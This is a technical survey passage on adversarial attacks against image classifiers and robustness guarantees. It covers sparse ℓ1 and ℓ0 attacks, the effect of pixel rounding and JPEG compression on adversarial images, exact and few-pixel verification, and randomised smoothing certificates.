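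They tested three attacks on six combinations of dataset and ordinarily trained classifier. In all 18 cases, the attack kept at least 95% of its original success rate (median 97%) when the change to each value was capped at some level of 32/255 or less. The largest change to any value fell by about 80% at the median, while the effective number of changed values nearly tripled. So on ordinary classifiers, the changes large enough to run into the limits of the pixel range result more from how ℓ1 attacks search than from any need for such large changes.

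The same attacks did badly if Shirian and colleagues let them finish first and then cut every change down to the cap. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with an ℓ1 radius of 4 and a cap of 16/255, the success rates were:

| Attack | Cap imposed afterwards | Cap imposed during the search |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1-APGD | 46.7% | 92.2% |
| FMN, which looks for the smallest perturbation | 3.8% | 91.9% |

Both columns use the same allowed set, so the gap of up to 88 points comes entirely from the search. This is the same failure as ℓ1-DeepFool's drop to 13%, but under a limit tighter than the pixel range.

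Some of the results show that the searches were imperfect. Against a vision transformer on ImageNet, ℓ1-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255, although every image allowed under the cap is also allowed without it. The cap seems to have steered the search towards better regions. On another ImageNet model, a cap of 64/255 gave ℓ1-APGD a lead of four points, but taking the best of five runs cut that lead to two.

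Results vary more among adversarially trained classifiers. ℓ1-APGD needed the full pixel range to keep 95% of its success against two transformers trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. Presumably this training had made many small, spread-out changes ineffective, so large changes worked best. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, another 2026 comparison, found that attacks on adversarially trained models generally change more values than attacks on ordinary ones. The two findings are compatible because an attack can change more values and still depend on a few large changes.

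### Attacks that count pixels

Under the ℓ0 limit, an attacker may change at most k pixels, each by any amount. Only the pixel range then limits the size of each change, and the best attacks use it directly. Croce and Hein proposed one such attack, CornerSearch, in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019). It considers only extreme colours, in which red, green and blue are each 0 or 1. Each pixel has eight such colours, so a CIFAR-10 image has 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 one-pixel variants. CornerSearch tries them all, ranks them by how far they push the classifier towards another class, and then tests random combinations that favour the higher-ranked variants.

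On CIFAR-10, the median successful CornerSearch attack changed two pixels, compared with 12 for SparseFool. SparseFool succeeded on every image and CornerSearch on 99.56%. The comparison is a little unfair to SparseFool, which minimises the ℓ1 size of the change rather than the number of pixels changed.

Croce and Hein also adapted projected gradient descent to the ℓ0 limit. Their projection first clips every proposed pixel to the valid range, then chooses the k pixels whose clipped values bring the image closest to the proposed point. Choosing before clipping could waste some of the k choices on pixels that clipping then returns almost to their original values.

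The gradient describes the effect of small changes, so it predicts the effect of changes this large poorly. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found that, on nine robust CIFAR-10 models, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of changing one more pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28. The gradient's signs were more useful. Together they select one of the eight extreme colours for each pixel, and that colour was the best of the eight in 26 to 36% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance.

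The paper's own attack, GRS, sets each new pixel to the colour that the signs indicate, and keeps a change only if the true loss improves. Without that check, the share of CIFAR-10 images it failed to break rose by 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points. In 17 of 18 settings, GRS beat sparse-AutoAttack, the standard ensemble of three attacks, or came within one point of it, using less than half of the ensemble's maximum compute.

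*A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) limits the size of each pixel's change as well as the number of pixels changed. It does this for single values, whole pixels and groups of pixels, to make sparse changes harder to see.

### Training classifiers against sparse attacks

Adversarial training depends on the attack that supplies the training images, and it used to fail for ℓ1 perturbations. Maini and colleagues reported that training on ordinary ℓ1 projected gradient descent produced a CIFAR-10 model with robust accuracy below 8% at ε = 12. Training had made the model's gradients useless to that attack.

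Croce and Hein saw a similar collapse when they trained with ten steps of SLIDE. Around iteration 4,000, robust accuracy against ℓ1-APGD fell to nearly zero while accuracy against SLIDE remained high, so testing with SLIDE alone would have made the model look robust.

Training with ten steps of ℓ1-APGD avoided the collapse. The resulting model classified 87.1% of unperturbed images correctly and 60.3% under ℓ1-AutoAttack, where the next best model reached 51.9%. The five older attacks together reduced its accuracy under attack slightly further, to 59.7%, which suggests that the model had adapted a little to the attack used in training.

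The exact projection may not be what made training work. Croce and Hein suspect that SLIDE's images all had about the same sparsity, so the classifier learned to resist only that kind of perturbation, but they say they have no final explanation. Their hypothesis is supported by the fact that training with SLIDE also avoided the collapse when each step changed 5% of the values instead of 1%, although final robust accuracy was then only around 50%.

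*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) argues that low-compute training against pixel-count attacks works only with a smoother loss. *S2O* (2026) starts from an existing method that trains for several limits at once and adds a penalty based on statistics of the network's weights. It reports the best results so far when an image counts as robust only if ℓ1 (radius 12), ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks all fail.

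Current models are harder to rank against sparse attacks than against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, because RobustBench's leaderboards omit sparse attacks. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) made the broadest recent comparison in *Adversarial Frontiers*, testing 20 CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with AutoAttack and new ensembles of attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation. Their main ℓ1 attack is a version of ℓ1-APGD that keeps the exact projection. For a selection of the models, the table gives the lower of the two robust accuracies measured with AutoAttack and the largest new ensemble.

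| Model | Trained against | ℓ1, radius 12 | ℓ∞, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang et al. | ℓ1 | 51.7% | 35.5% |
| Rade et al. | ℓ2 | 43.1% | 44.0% |
| Maini et al. | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| Cui et al. | ℓ∞ | 9.5% | 67.8% |
| Zhong et al. (sTRADES) | ℓ0, up to 120 pixels | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Jiang and colleagues' model has the highest ℓ1 robust accuracy in this group, but the group does not include Croce and Hein's 2021 model, which scores higher, at 59.7%. The measurements now look fairly settled. Before 2021, changing the attack could change a model's measured robust accuracy by 50 points, but on the 13 models that Scionis and colleagues held back for testing, their largest ensemble lowered ℓ1 robust accuracy by only 0.6 points on average compared with AutoAttack.

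sTRADES, in the last row of the table, ranks first of the 20 models under the ℓ0 limit, and with 20 changed pixels it withstands GRS on 58% of images. Surprisingly, it has almost no robustness to an ℓ1 budget of 12. Its training covered large changes to a limited number of pixels, whereas an ℓ1 attacker can make small changes to many pixels. A budget of 12 is enough to change 3,060 of an image's 3,072 values by 1/255 each.

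## Whole-number pixel values

An attacker who must deliver an 8-bit image file can only change pixel values by whole grey levels, which are 1/255 apart. At the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, a value at least eight levels from both limits has 17 options, because it can stay the same or change by up to eight levels in either direction. A black value has only nine, because it can't decrease. A radius of 8.9/255 allows the same images as 8/255. Below 1/255, only the original image is allowed, so robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy.

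At a radius of exactly 1/255, most values have three options, and a CIFAR-10 image has up to 3^3072, or about 10^1466, allowed versions. That can be enough to defeat an undefended network. In *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, Shin and Song (2017) attacked a ResNet-50 classifier on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, converting every input to 8-bit values before classifying it. Ten small steps of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), with a total change of at most one grey level per value, reduced accuracy from 70.7% to 1.6%. The network's true robust accuracy on whole-number images therefore falls from 70.7% to 1.6% or less when the radius reaches 1/255.

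Carlini and Wagner fooled another ImageNet network, Inception v3, by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. This leaves two options per value instead of three, since an even value can only rise by one and an odd value can only fall by one.

At larger radii, the whole-number grid weakens an ℓ∞ attacker even less. The most damaging perturbation against a linear classifier moves each value by the full radius or to its limit, so it lies on the grid if the radius is a whole number of levels. Rounding never takes an image out of an ℓ∞ ball with such a radius, but it can take one out of an ℓ2 ball. The usual CIFAR-10 ℓ2 radius of 0.5 is 127.5 grey levels, and if rounding errors are spread evenly between −½ and ½, they lengthen a perturbation of that size to about 128.5 levels. An attacker can offset this by shrinking the perturbation by less than 1% before rounding.

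### Success rates after rounding

Most attacks search the continuous range of pixel values and produce fractional ones. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, analysed 35 methods for finding adversarial images and concluded that rounding could undo the results of 29 of them. They then ran 20 publicly available tools, converted each tool's output to whole numbers with its own conversion code, and classified the images again. For 14 of the tools, some images that had succeeded as attacks no longer did after conversion.

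Bu and colleagues measured the loss as a gap, the share of successful attacks that stop working after conversion. If an attack succeeds on 94% of images before conversion and 11% afterwards, the gap is (94 − 11)/94, or 88.3%. Eight tools had gaps above 50%. The table gives some of the ImageNet results. The last four attacks listed have access only to the classifier's outputs, not its gradients.

| Attack | Network | Success before conversion | Success after conversion | Gap |
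|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | Inception v3 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| L-BFGS | Inception v3 | 100% | 77% | 23% |
| DeepFool | ResNet-34 | 100% | 23% | 77% |
| Carlini and Wagner, ℓ2 | Inception v3 | 100% | 10% | 90% |
| GenAttack | Inception v3 | 100% | 91% | 9% |
| NES-PGD | Inception v3 | 100% | 53% | 47% |
| Boundary attack | VGG-19 | 100% | 28% | 72% |
| Bandits | Inception v3 | 94% | 11% | 88.3% |

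BIM, the basic iterative method, repeats FGSM in steps of a whole number of grey levels. It starts from a stored image, so its pixel values remain whole numbers.

Bu and colleagues acknowledge that the table does not rank the attacks fairly. They kept each tool's default settings and usually the network that came with it. Some attacks had to produce a particular wrong class, while for others any wrong class counted as success. The ImageNet results are based on 100 images. They tested several other tools on MNIST, in one case with only 20 images.

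A comparison within a single attack gives stronger evidence. By default, the Foolbox version of BIM ends with a binary search along the line between the original and adversarial images for the point where the classifier's output changes. Switching this search on raised BIM's gap from 0% to 90%. The search shrinks the perturbation but leaves the image with fractional pixel values, barely across the decision boundary.

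Carlini and Wagner had described the damage from rounding as slight, which is hard to reconcile with a fall from 100% to 10%. Part of the explanation seems to be that they could repair an attack broken by rounding with a greedy search of neighbouring grid points, changing one pixel value at a time until it worked again. They report that this search never failed, and they counted an attack as successful only if it worked after conversion to whole numbers.

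Bu and colleagues obtained the version with the greedy search from Carlini, but it handled only MNIST, so their ImageNet runs did not use it. On 200 MNIST digits with plain rounding, the attack succeeded 88% of the time when any wrong class counted and 75% when it had to produce a chosen class. The greedy search restored both rates to 100% without larger perturbations.

Changing the settings of tools without such a repair helped less. Bu and colleagues tried to reduce the damage from rounding for nine attacks by fixing the step size, allowing larger perturbations or requiring more confident errors. Only three improved, and they needed either more queries to the classifier or more visible changes. Several users had already asked on the tools' GitHub pages why their adversarial images stopped working once saved. Tools that try to prove robustness may also find counterexamples that stop working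 once rounded.

### Why rounding erases weak perturbations

In *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020) attribute the losses to the size of the perturbations. Let x be a stored image and u the attack's change, both in grey levels. Since every value of x is a whole number, rounding x + u gives the same result as rounding u and adding it to x, so any change smaller than half a grey level disappears.

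FGSM is the extreme case, because it changes every value by the same amount ε. If ε is below half a grey level, rounding restores the original image. If ε is between half a level and one level, rounding increases every change to a full level.

For other attacks, Bonnet and colleagues model the perturbation u as a random direction of fixed length. When changes are large compared with a grey level, the rounding error behaves like independent noise and adds 1/12 to the mean squared change per value. Small changes mostly round to zero. In an ImageNet image of 299 × 299 pixels, rounding shrinks the perturbation if its mean squared change is below about 0.08, or a typical change of 0.28 grey levels.

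With 268,203 values, the individual changes in this model are close to normally distributed, which makes the loss from rounding easy to calculate. If the typical change is 0.2 grey levels, only about 1.2% of the values differ from the original after rounding. If it is 0.1, the expected number of values that differ is 0.15, so the rounded image is usually identical to the original.

Rounding can also preserve a perturbation's size but remove much of its effect. Suppose u follows the gradient of a linear score, so that the change to each pixel value is proportional to that value's weight in the score. At the 0.08 threshold, rounding leaves the mean squared change the same, but the score moves only about 60% as much, because rounding discards thousands of small useful changes and enlarges the few that were above half a grey level. When the typical change is one full grey level, the rounding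 errors almost cancel and the effect on the score is nearly unchanged.

Attacks that minimise the perturbation are especially vulnerable to rounding because they stop close to the decision boundary, where even a slight weakening of the perturbation can put the image back on the correct side.

### Choosing which way to round

Bonnet and colleagues' quantiser rounds each changed value up or down to a whole number by weighing the squared size of the final change against its effect on the classifier, rather than always rounding to the nearest one. They measure that effect with a loss equal to the probability of the correct class minus that of the class the attack was pushing towards, so a negative loss means the attack has worked.

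With n values there are almost 2^n combinations, too many to try. But if the loss is treated as linear near the attack's output, the problem splits into n separate choices. Let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to one value, and let c be that value's change u rounded up. The final change e is then either c or c − 1, and the quantiser minimises

e² + λge,

where λ sets how much the loss counts against the size of the change. Rounding up is at least as good as rounding down when

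c² + λgc ≤ (c − 1)² + λg(c − 1).

Expanding the square and cancelling leaves the rule: round up if λg ≤ 1 − 2c, and otherwise round down.

If the attack raised a value by less than one grey level, then c = 1, and the value goes up a full level if g ≤ −1/λ and returns to its original value otherwise. The quantiser treats changes of 0.1 and 0.9 the same way, because only the gradient decides between the two whole numbers. If the attack raised a value by between one and two levels, going to two instead of one requires g ≤ −3/λ, since the second level adds three times as much to the squared size as the first. When a weak attack changes nearly every value slightly, the quantiser therefore changes only the values that matter most, each by a full grey level.

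Both extremes of λ work badly. At λ = 0, the quantiser always moves towards the original image, which erases every change smaller than one level. As λ grows without limit, the quantiser's choice depends only on the sign of g, regardless of the size of the change. In an FGSM test on ResNet-18, this setting returned about half of the values to their originals. Bonnet and colleagues had expected few such reversals, because FGSM had already moved every value in the direction given by its gradient. The gradient had evidently changed sign for many values between the original image and the perturbed one.

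The best λ is the smallest one that still fools the classifier. Each pixel value switches from one whole number to the other at a known λ, so Bonnet and colleagues sort these switching points and run a binary search over them. The linear approximation is often poor on ordinary networks, so they use it only to decide and rank the switches. They check each candidate on the network itself. On ImageNet this takes at most 18 checks, plus one gradient calculation.

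They tested the method on the 1,000 images from the NIPS 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. On ResNet-18, ordinary rounding ruined all four attacks, whereas their quantiser almost restored the success rates of the unrounded versions. The iterative attacks were slightly weaker than without rounding, but FGSM improved by ten percentage points at a typical change of 0.4 grey levels. FGSM could improve because it is a crude search, and the quantiser in effect gives it a second step with a new gradient. A restriction can't make the best possible attack stronger.

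The failures after plain rounding therefore come from how the attack converts pixel values to whole numbers. Adversarial images with whole-number values exist at about the same distance from the original image as those with fractional values, and an attacker can find them with little computation.

### Ordinary and adversarially trained networks

Bonnet and colleagues also compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one adversarially trained on ℓ2 attacks. The quantiser roughly preserved or improved the attacks on both, but attacks on the adversarially trained network required far larger changes. The table gives the typical change per value, in grey levels, for four images attacked with projected gradient descent. An asterisk marks perturbed images the network still classified correctly.

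| Image | Ordinary, rounded | Ordinary, quantiser | Adversarially trained, rounded | Adversarially trained, quantiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street sign | 0.23* | 0.32 | 7.16* | 6.91 |
| Baseball | 0.31* | 0.51 | 9.84* | 9.68 |
| Zebra | 0.33* | 0.42 | 9.09 | 8.79 |
| School bus | 0.33* | 0.45 | 12.06* | 11.82 |

Fooling the adversarially trained network took changes 19 to 26 times as large as fooling the ordinary network, although Bonnet and colleagues chose these images because their distortion was among the most visible. The trained network's robustness also came with lower accuracy on unaltered competition images, 69.1% against 92.7% for the ordinary network.

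Rounding failed on the ordinary network because the attack's changes were small. On the trained network, the changes were seven to twelve levels and rounding errors were tiny by comparison, yet rounding still failed on three of the four images. The attack had presumably left those three so close to the decision boundary that a tiny error restored the correct label. The quantiser succeeded on all three, with slightly smaller perturbations than rounding had left.

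### Keeping to the grid during the search

An attacker can also keep pixel values whole throughout the search. DDN, an ℓ2 attack, enlarges its perturbation while the classifier is right, shrinks it once the classifier is wrong, and rounds the image after every step. Bonnet and colleagues compared DDN with projected gradient descent and Carlini and Wagner's attack, limiting each to 100 gradient calculations and applying their own quantiser to the last two at the end. DDN did worse than both. Rounding interfered with its control of the perturbation's size.

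Removing the rounding and applying the quantiser once at the end made DDN stronger. Applying the quantiser after every step worked best, because later steps could then correct the errors of earlier ones. Similarly, capping individual changes weakened sparse attacks far less when the cap was imposed during the search than afterwards. But DDN's original version shows that imposing a constraint during the search isn't enough if the method is poor.

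Bu and colleagues built an attack that needs no gradients and searches only whole-number perturbations. It draws a few at random, ranks them by how close they bring the classifier to an error, and uses the lower-ranked ones to narrow the range from which it draws new values. With changes of up to ten grey levels on ImageNet, it succeeded on 99% of images when any wrong class would do and 96% when it had to produce a chosen class. GenAttack, the best of the other gradient-free attacks, reached 93% and 84% after its perturbations were converted to whole numbers. It had reached 100% on both before conversion, so the new attack's lead comes from using whole numbers throughout, not from a generally stronger search.

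The same attack also fooled the winning defence from the NIPS 2017 competition on all 100 test images, with changes of up to 32 levels.

### Whether attackers can submit unrounded values

Bonnet and colleagues examined 25 papers on adversarial attacks from two computer-vision conferences in 2019 and found that only three clearly worked with whole-number images. The rules of the NIPS 2017 competition had explicitly allowed fractional pixel values. Its organisers, Kurakin and colleagues, assumed an attacker could choose the exact floating-point numbers that enter the network. As a realistic case, they suggested someone who uploads a PNG file designed to be read incorrectly.

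Bonnet and colleagues call it a misconception that an attacker who knows everything about a network can give it any pixel values. Such an attacker can build a copy and feed it any numbers, but the aim is to fool the original, which sits behind someone else's software and accepts image files. Dividing the pixel values by 255 doesn't give the attacker more options, since the 256 possible whole numbers become 256 possible fractions. They add that a file designed to be misread is an attack on the program that loads images, and that an attacker capable of this would have no reason to stay within the range from 0 to 1 either. They also find it funny that the simplest defence against most published attacks would be to check whether the input values are whole numbers.

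This objection seems right for a service that accepts uploaded files, but resizing complicates it. Many services shrink an image before classifying it. If the software halves the width and height by averaging each 2 × 2 block and keeps the fractions, raising one of the four pixels by a grey level raises the average by a quarter of a level. An attacker with an ordinary file can therefore control the network's input more finely than whole grey levels allow. Bonnet and colleagues note that resized values may be fractional but stress that the attacker has no direct access to them. Changing those values indirectly, through the uploaded file, could be enough.

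Whether pixel values must be whole numbers also matters less for defences than for attacks, because a classifier that is truly robust over the whole pixel box is also robust on the grid of whole-number values inside it. But an attack that succeeds with unrounded values does not yet show that any image file would fool the classifier.

### JPEG files and recompression

JPEG compression also rounds to whole numbers, but it rounds frequency coefficients instead of pixel values. As Shin and Song describe it, the encoder separates brightness from colour, halves the resolution of the colour channels in each direction, and cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 values. It then converts each block into 64 coefficients, which range from the block's average to its finest checkered pattern. Finally, it divides each coefficient by an entry in a table and rounds the result. The entries are larger for fine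 patterns because people notice them less.

At quality 50, the brightness table's entry is 16 for the average and 99 for the finest pattern. If the original image's coefficients are already multiples of these entries, a change to one of them survives rounding only if it exceeds half its entry, which is 8 for the average and 49.5 for the finest pattern. Changing all 64 pixels of a block by one grey level can move the average's coefficient by 8 but the finest pattern's by at most about 6.6. An attacker therefore has to change pixels by just over one grey level to shift the average and by about 7.5 to shift the finest pattern. The larger change takes up almost all of the usual ℓ∞ budget to shift a single coefficient.

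*MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) develops perturbations that people can add to their own photographs to stop others from training a deepfake generator on them. It reports that JPEG compression at quality 50 preserves at least about 95% of the average coefficient's size, but only 15 to 20% for the finest patterns. Optimising the perturbations through a simulated JPEG encoder moves them into low and middle frequencies, where they are more likely to survive compression.

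Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, suspected that adversarial perturbations take an image out of the set of JPEG images. They found that compressing the image again often restored the correct label after a small FGSM perturbation but not after a larger one. Others later proposed compression as a defence.

An attacker who expects compression can include it in the search. Compression involves rounding, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, so Shin and Song replaced rounding with the function round(x) + (x − round(x))³. This function stays within 0.125 of true rounding and has a usable gradient nearly everywhere. The table shows how often their attack made ResNet-50 choose a particular wrong class out of 1,000, with changes of up to seven grey levels. The columns give the compression that the classifier applied before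 predicting.

| Attack prepared for | No compression | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 99.2% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Quality 25 | 1.3% | 3.3% | 14.2% | 64.5% |
| All four settings together | 97.2% | 90.5% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

An attack prepared for one quality level mostly failed at the others, and also failed on uncompressed images. An attack prepared for all four settings at once avoided this problem with little loss of effectiveness. At quality 25, it did better than the attack prepared for that setting alone. Both had the same ℓ∞ limit, so the search for quality 25 alone must have failed to find more effective perturbations within that limit.

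In *Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization*, Soares de Souza, Meißner and Geierhos (2025) extended this approach to attacks that minimise the visible change and added a search over compression settings. They report that, for the same amount of perturbation, their attacks succeed more often than earlier compression-resistant attacks based on projected gradients.

Other researchers produce the JPEG file directly, so the attacker decides how each coefficient is rounded. *On Generating JPEG Adversarial Images* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses the gradient with respect to the coefficients to guide the rounding, in a fast and an iterative version. In *Generating Adversarial Images in Quantized Domains*, Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2022) extend their quantiser to JPEG coefficients and add control over the largest pixel change. They find that quantising this way adds no distortion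 and that the files also challenge defences based on JPEG compression.

Even when an attacker uploads a valid JPEG file, the website may resize or compress the image again. Attackers have tested the effect of this processing on detectors of AI-generated images, using perturbations of two to eight grey levels that make a generated image pass as real. According to *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026), compression at quality 90 weakened the attacks slightly. Heavier compression did not protect the detectors, because it also made them worse at their ordinary task, and the perturbed images generally still passed.

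Recompression can even trigger an attack. *CAA* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines a low-frequency perturbation that fools the classifier with a high-frequency one that hides its effect. The image gets its correct label when a detector inspects it on arrival. Resizing or JPEG compression then removes much of the high-frequency part, and the low-frequency part fools the classifier. Because the attacker doesn't know the exact settings in advance, Zou and colleagues trained the low-frequency part on many scales and compression levels. Against networks trained to resist attacks, the images appeared harmless before processing in more than 84% of cases on average, and the attack's average success rate after processing reached 96.3%.

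## Robustness guarantees over valid images

A certificate for a set of allowed inputs also covers every smaller set inside it, so a classifier certified without regard to the pixel range still has a guarantee for all the valid images in that set. Adversarial examples carry over in the opposite direction. An example found in a small set also counts in every larger set that contains it, but an attack that ignores the pixel range may produce an input that isn't a valid image.

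Ignoring the valid pixel range can make robustness guarantees too pessimistic. If a classifier errs only on points in the perturbation ball with a negative pixel value, no sound method can certify it over the whole ball, even though it classifies every valid image in the ball correctly.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier proves robustness. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that accuracy under AutoAttack is always at least this high. This holds when the proof covers every image the attack is allowed to produce. If the proof covers only valid images and the attack may go outside the valid pixel range, the attack can succeed on a certified image even though both results are correct.

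### How the range tightens a bound

Many verifiers work through a network layer by layer, calculating the lowest and highest value each neuron can take. Suppose a neuron computes z = 2x₁ − 2x₂ + 2.1 from two pixel values and passes the result to a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The image is (0, 0.95) and the ℓ∞ radius is 0.1.

| Allowed set | x₁ | x₂ | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball alone | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.85 to 1.05 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
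| Ball and pixel box | 0 to 0.1 | 0.85 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.6 |

With the box, z is always positive, so the ReLU changes nothing and the verifier can treat it exactly. Without the box, z may be positive or negative, so fast verifiers replace the ReLU's graph with a region bounded by straight lines. The upper line runs from 0 at z = −0.2 to 0.6 at z = 0.6, so at z = 0 the region allows outputs up to 0.15, although the true output is 0. This error carries into later layers, where further approximation adds to it.

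For ℓ∞, the extra precision takes almost no additional computation, because the verifier only has to clip each pixel's interval to the valid range. On average, clipping narrows the first layer's intervals by the same proportion as it reduces an attacker's gain against a linear score, so it helps far more for a digit on a black background than for a photograph with few values near black or white.

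ℓ2 balls cause a different problem. Bound propagation, as this layer-by-layer method is known, often encloses the ball in an ℓ∞ box. According to *SDP-CROWN* (2025), this can increase the effective radius by a factor of √n for n values, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10. The pixel range does little to repair this. At a radius of 0.5, every value can still move by 0.5 in at least one direction without leaving the range, so the farthest corner of the enclosing box can still be a valid image. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) works with ellipsoids directly, but its statement of the problem includes no pixel range. Its guarantees hold for valid images all the same.

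### Exact verification

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) introduced MIPVerify, which includes the valid pixel range in its problem statement. MIPVerify searches for an image x′ that lies in the permitted neighbourhood of x, has every pixel within the valid range, and gives some wrong class a higher score than the correct one. If no such x′ exists, the classifier is robust at x.

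To make this search exact, MIPVerify describes each ReLU with linear inequalities and a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If the input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the output y satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 0 forces y to be 0, and a = 1 forces y to equal z. A neuron whose input can't change sign needs no such variable. The neuron in the example above needs one only if the pixel box is left out. This matters because the worst-case running time is exponential in the number of neurons whose sign is undecided, according to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025). In one of Tjeng and colleagues' MNIST networks, only about 121 of 4,804 ReLUs were undecided on average at a radius of 0.1.

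Applying the restriction early makes the calculation much faster. When Tjeng and colleagues computed the neurons' bounds over the entire pixel box and imposed the radius only afterwards, the final problem was the same, but the average time per image rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds, not counting an hour of preparation that all the images could share.

MIPVerify is a complete verifier, meaning that, given enough time, it either proves robustness or finds a counterexample for every image. Its results show how far robustness estimates from attacks and weaker proofs can be from the true value. The table lists robust accuracies, calculated from Tjeng and colleagues' error rates, for four networks trained for provable robustness. The CIFAR-10 entries are ranges because some searches hit the 20-minute limit.

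| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Projected gradient descent | MIPVerify | Best earlier certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 51.77% | 49.80–50.16% | 46.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 23.48% | 22.40–22.71% | 21.48% |

At the largest MNIST radius, the attack overstated robustness by almost ten points and the earlier certificate understated it by more than 13.

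Even an exact proof applies only to the verifier's model of the network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) built networks with hidden behaviour that depends on details of floating-point arithmetic, and MIPVerify wrongly certified 97% robust accuracy for some of them.

### Proofs against few-pixel changes

A useful proof against an attacker who may change t pixels by any amount has to include the valid pixel range. The set of allowed images is also not convex, because the average of two images that each change a different set of t pixels can differ from the original in up to 2t pixels. This makes bound propagation harder to apply, since it works with convex sets.

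*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) identifies the smallest convex set that contains all the allowed images. For greyscale images, this set is the overlap of the pixel box with a stretched ℓ1 ball. The ball contains the images whose pixel changes, each measured as a fraction of the room available in that direction, add up to at most t, the number of pixels an attacker may change. For example, raising a pixel from 0.2 to 0.6 uses half of the available 0.8, so it counts as half a pixel.

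Suppose t = 2 and four pixels could lower a neuron's value by at most 5, 3, 2 and 1. The box alone allows a total drop of 11, because all four pixels can change. The stretched ball alone allows 10, because the attacker can change the strongest pixel by twice as much as its valid range allows. Their intersection allows 5 + 3 = 8, exactly the largest drop an attacker limited to two pixels can achieve.

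Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen also prove that, as the number of pixels grows, the stretched ball's volume becomes almost equal to that of its overlap with the box. The ball still gives much looser bounds than the overlap, because a bound depends on a set's extreme points, even when the region near them has almost no volume. Using the exact bounds made the leading complete few-pixel verifier 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest benchmarks.

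There are still about 2.4 × 10^12 ways to choose five pixels from a 28 × 28 image. Earlier verifiers split this problem into sets of pixels, each large enough to contain all five changed pixels. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) instead uses conditions such as "at least two of the five changed pixels lie in this set", which leaves the other three free to be anywhere. If the bound proves a case safe, the method discards all the more specific cases within it. Otherwise, it shrinks the set or fixes another changed pixel. Once all five are fixed, an exact solver like MIPVerify's settles any remaining case.

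With five changed pixels, FocusBranch verified 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's verifier, the strongest competitor, verified 42.5% and 61.4%. The average times were 75 and 151 seconds. The tests used classifiers for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

### Randomised smoothing

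Researchers use randomised smoothing for networks too large for these methods. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and outputs the class with the most votes. A small perturbation barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can shift only a limited share of the votes, whichever network classifies them.

With normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, the certified ℓ2 radius is

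(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) derives it. Here p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the top two classes, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.64. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) stresses that such bounds depend on the vote share and the distance, and not on the image itself. A black image therefore gets the same radius as a grey one with the same votes, although half of the directions around each black value lead out of range.

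The valid pixel range matters more for ℓ1 certificates. Voracek and Hein (2023), in *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints*, derived new formulae that account for it and report significant improvements with the same classifiers and noise.

Uniform noise gives an idea of where such a gain can come from. If each pixel value gets independent noise between −λ and λ, the noisy copies of an image fill a cube of side 2λ. A perturbation δ shifts this cube, and votes can change only where the old and new cubes don't overlap. When no |δ_i| exceeds 2λ, that part makes up a share

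1 − Π(1 − |δ_i|/(2λ))

of the cube. For a given ℓ1 size r, the share is largest when the whole perturbation falls on one value, where it equals r/(2λ). The standard certificate assumes this worst case, so its radius is λ(p_A − p_B).

If the image must stay valid, no pixel value can change by more than 1. A perturbation of ℓ1 size 4 must therefore change at least four values, so the share of votes affected is at most 1 − (1 − 1/(2λ))⁴. At λ = 6.06, this reduces the largest possible loss of votes from 33.0% to 29.1%. For a class with 83% of the votes and a single rival with the rest, the certified radius grows from 4.0 to about 4.7. With a unanimous vote, it grows from 6.06 to 8.05.

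### Splitting the pixel range

Noise of up to 6.06 in either direction is very large for values between 0 and 1. About 92% of the noisy values land between 1 − λ and λ, where any original value was equally likely to produce them, so they carry no information about the original. The classifier has to learn to ignore all of these values, which are scattered over an interval 11 units wide.

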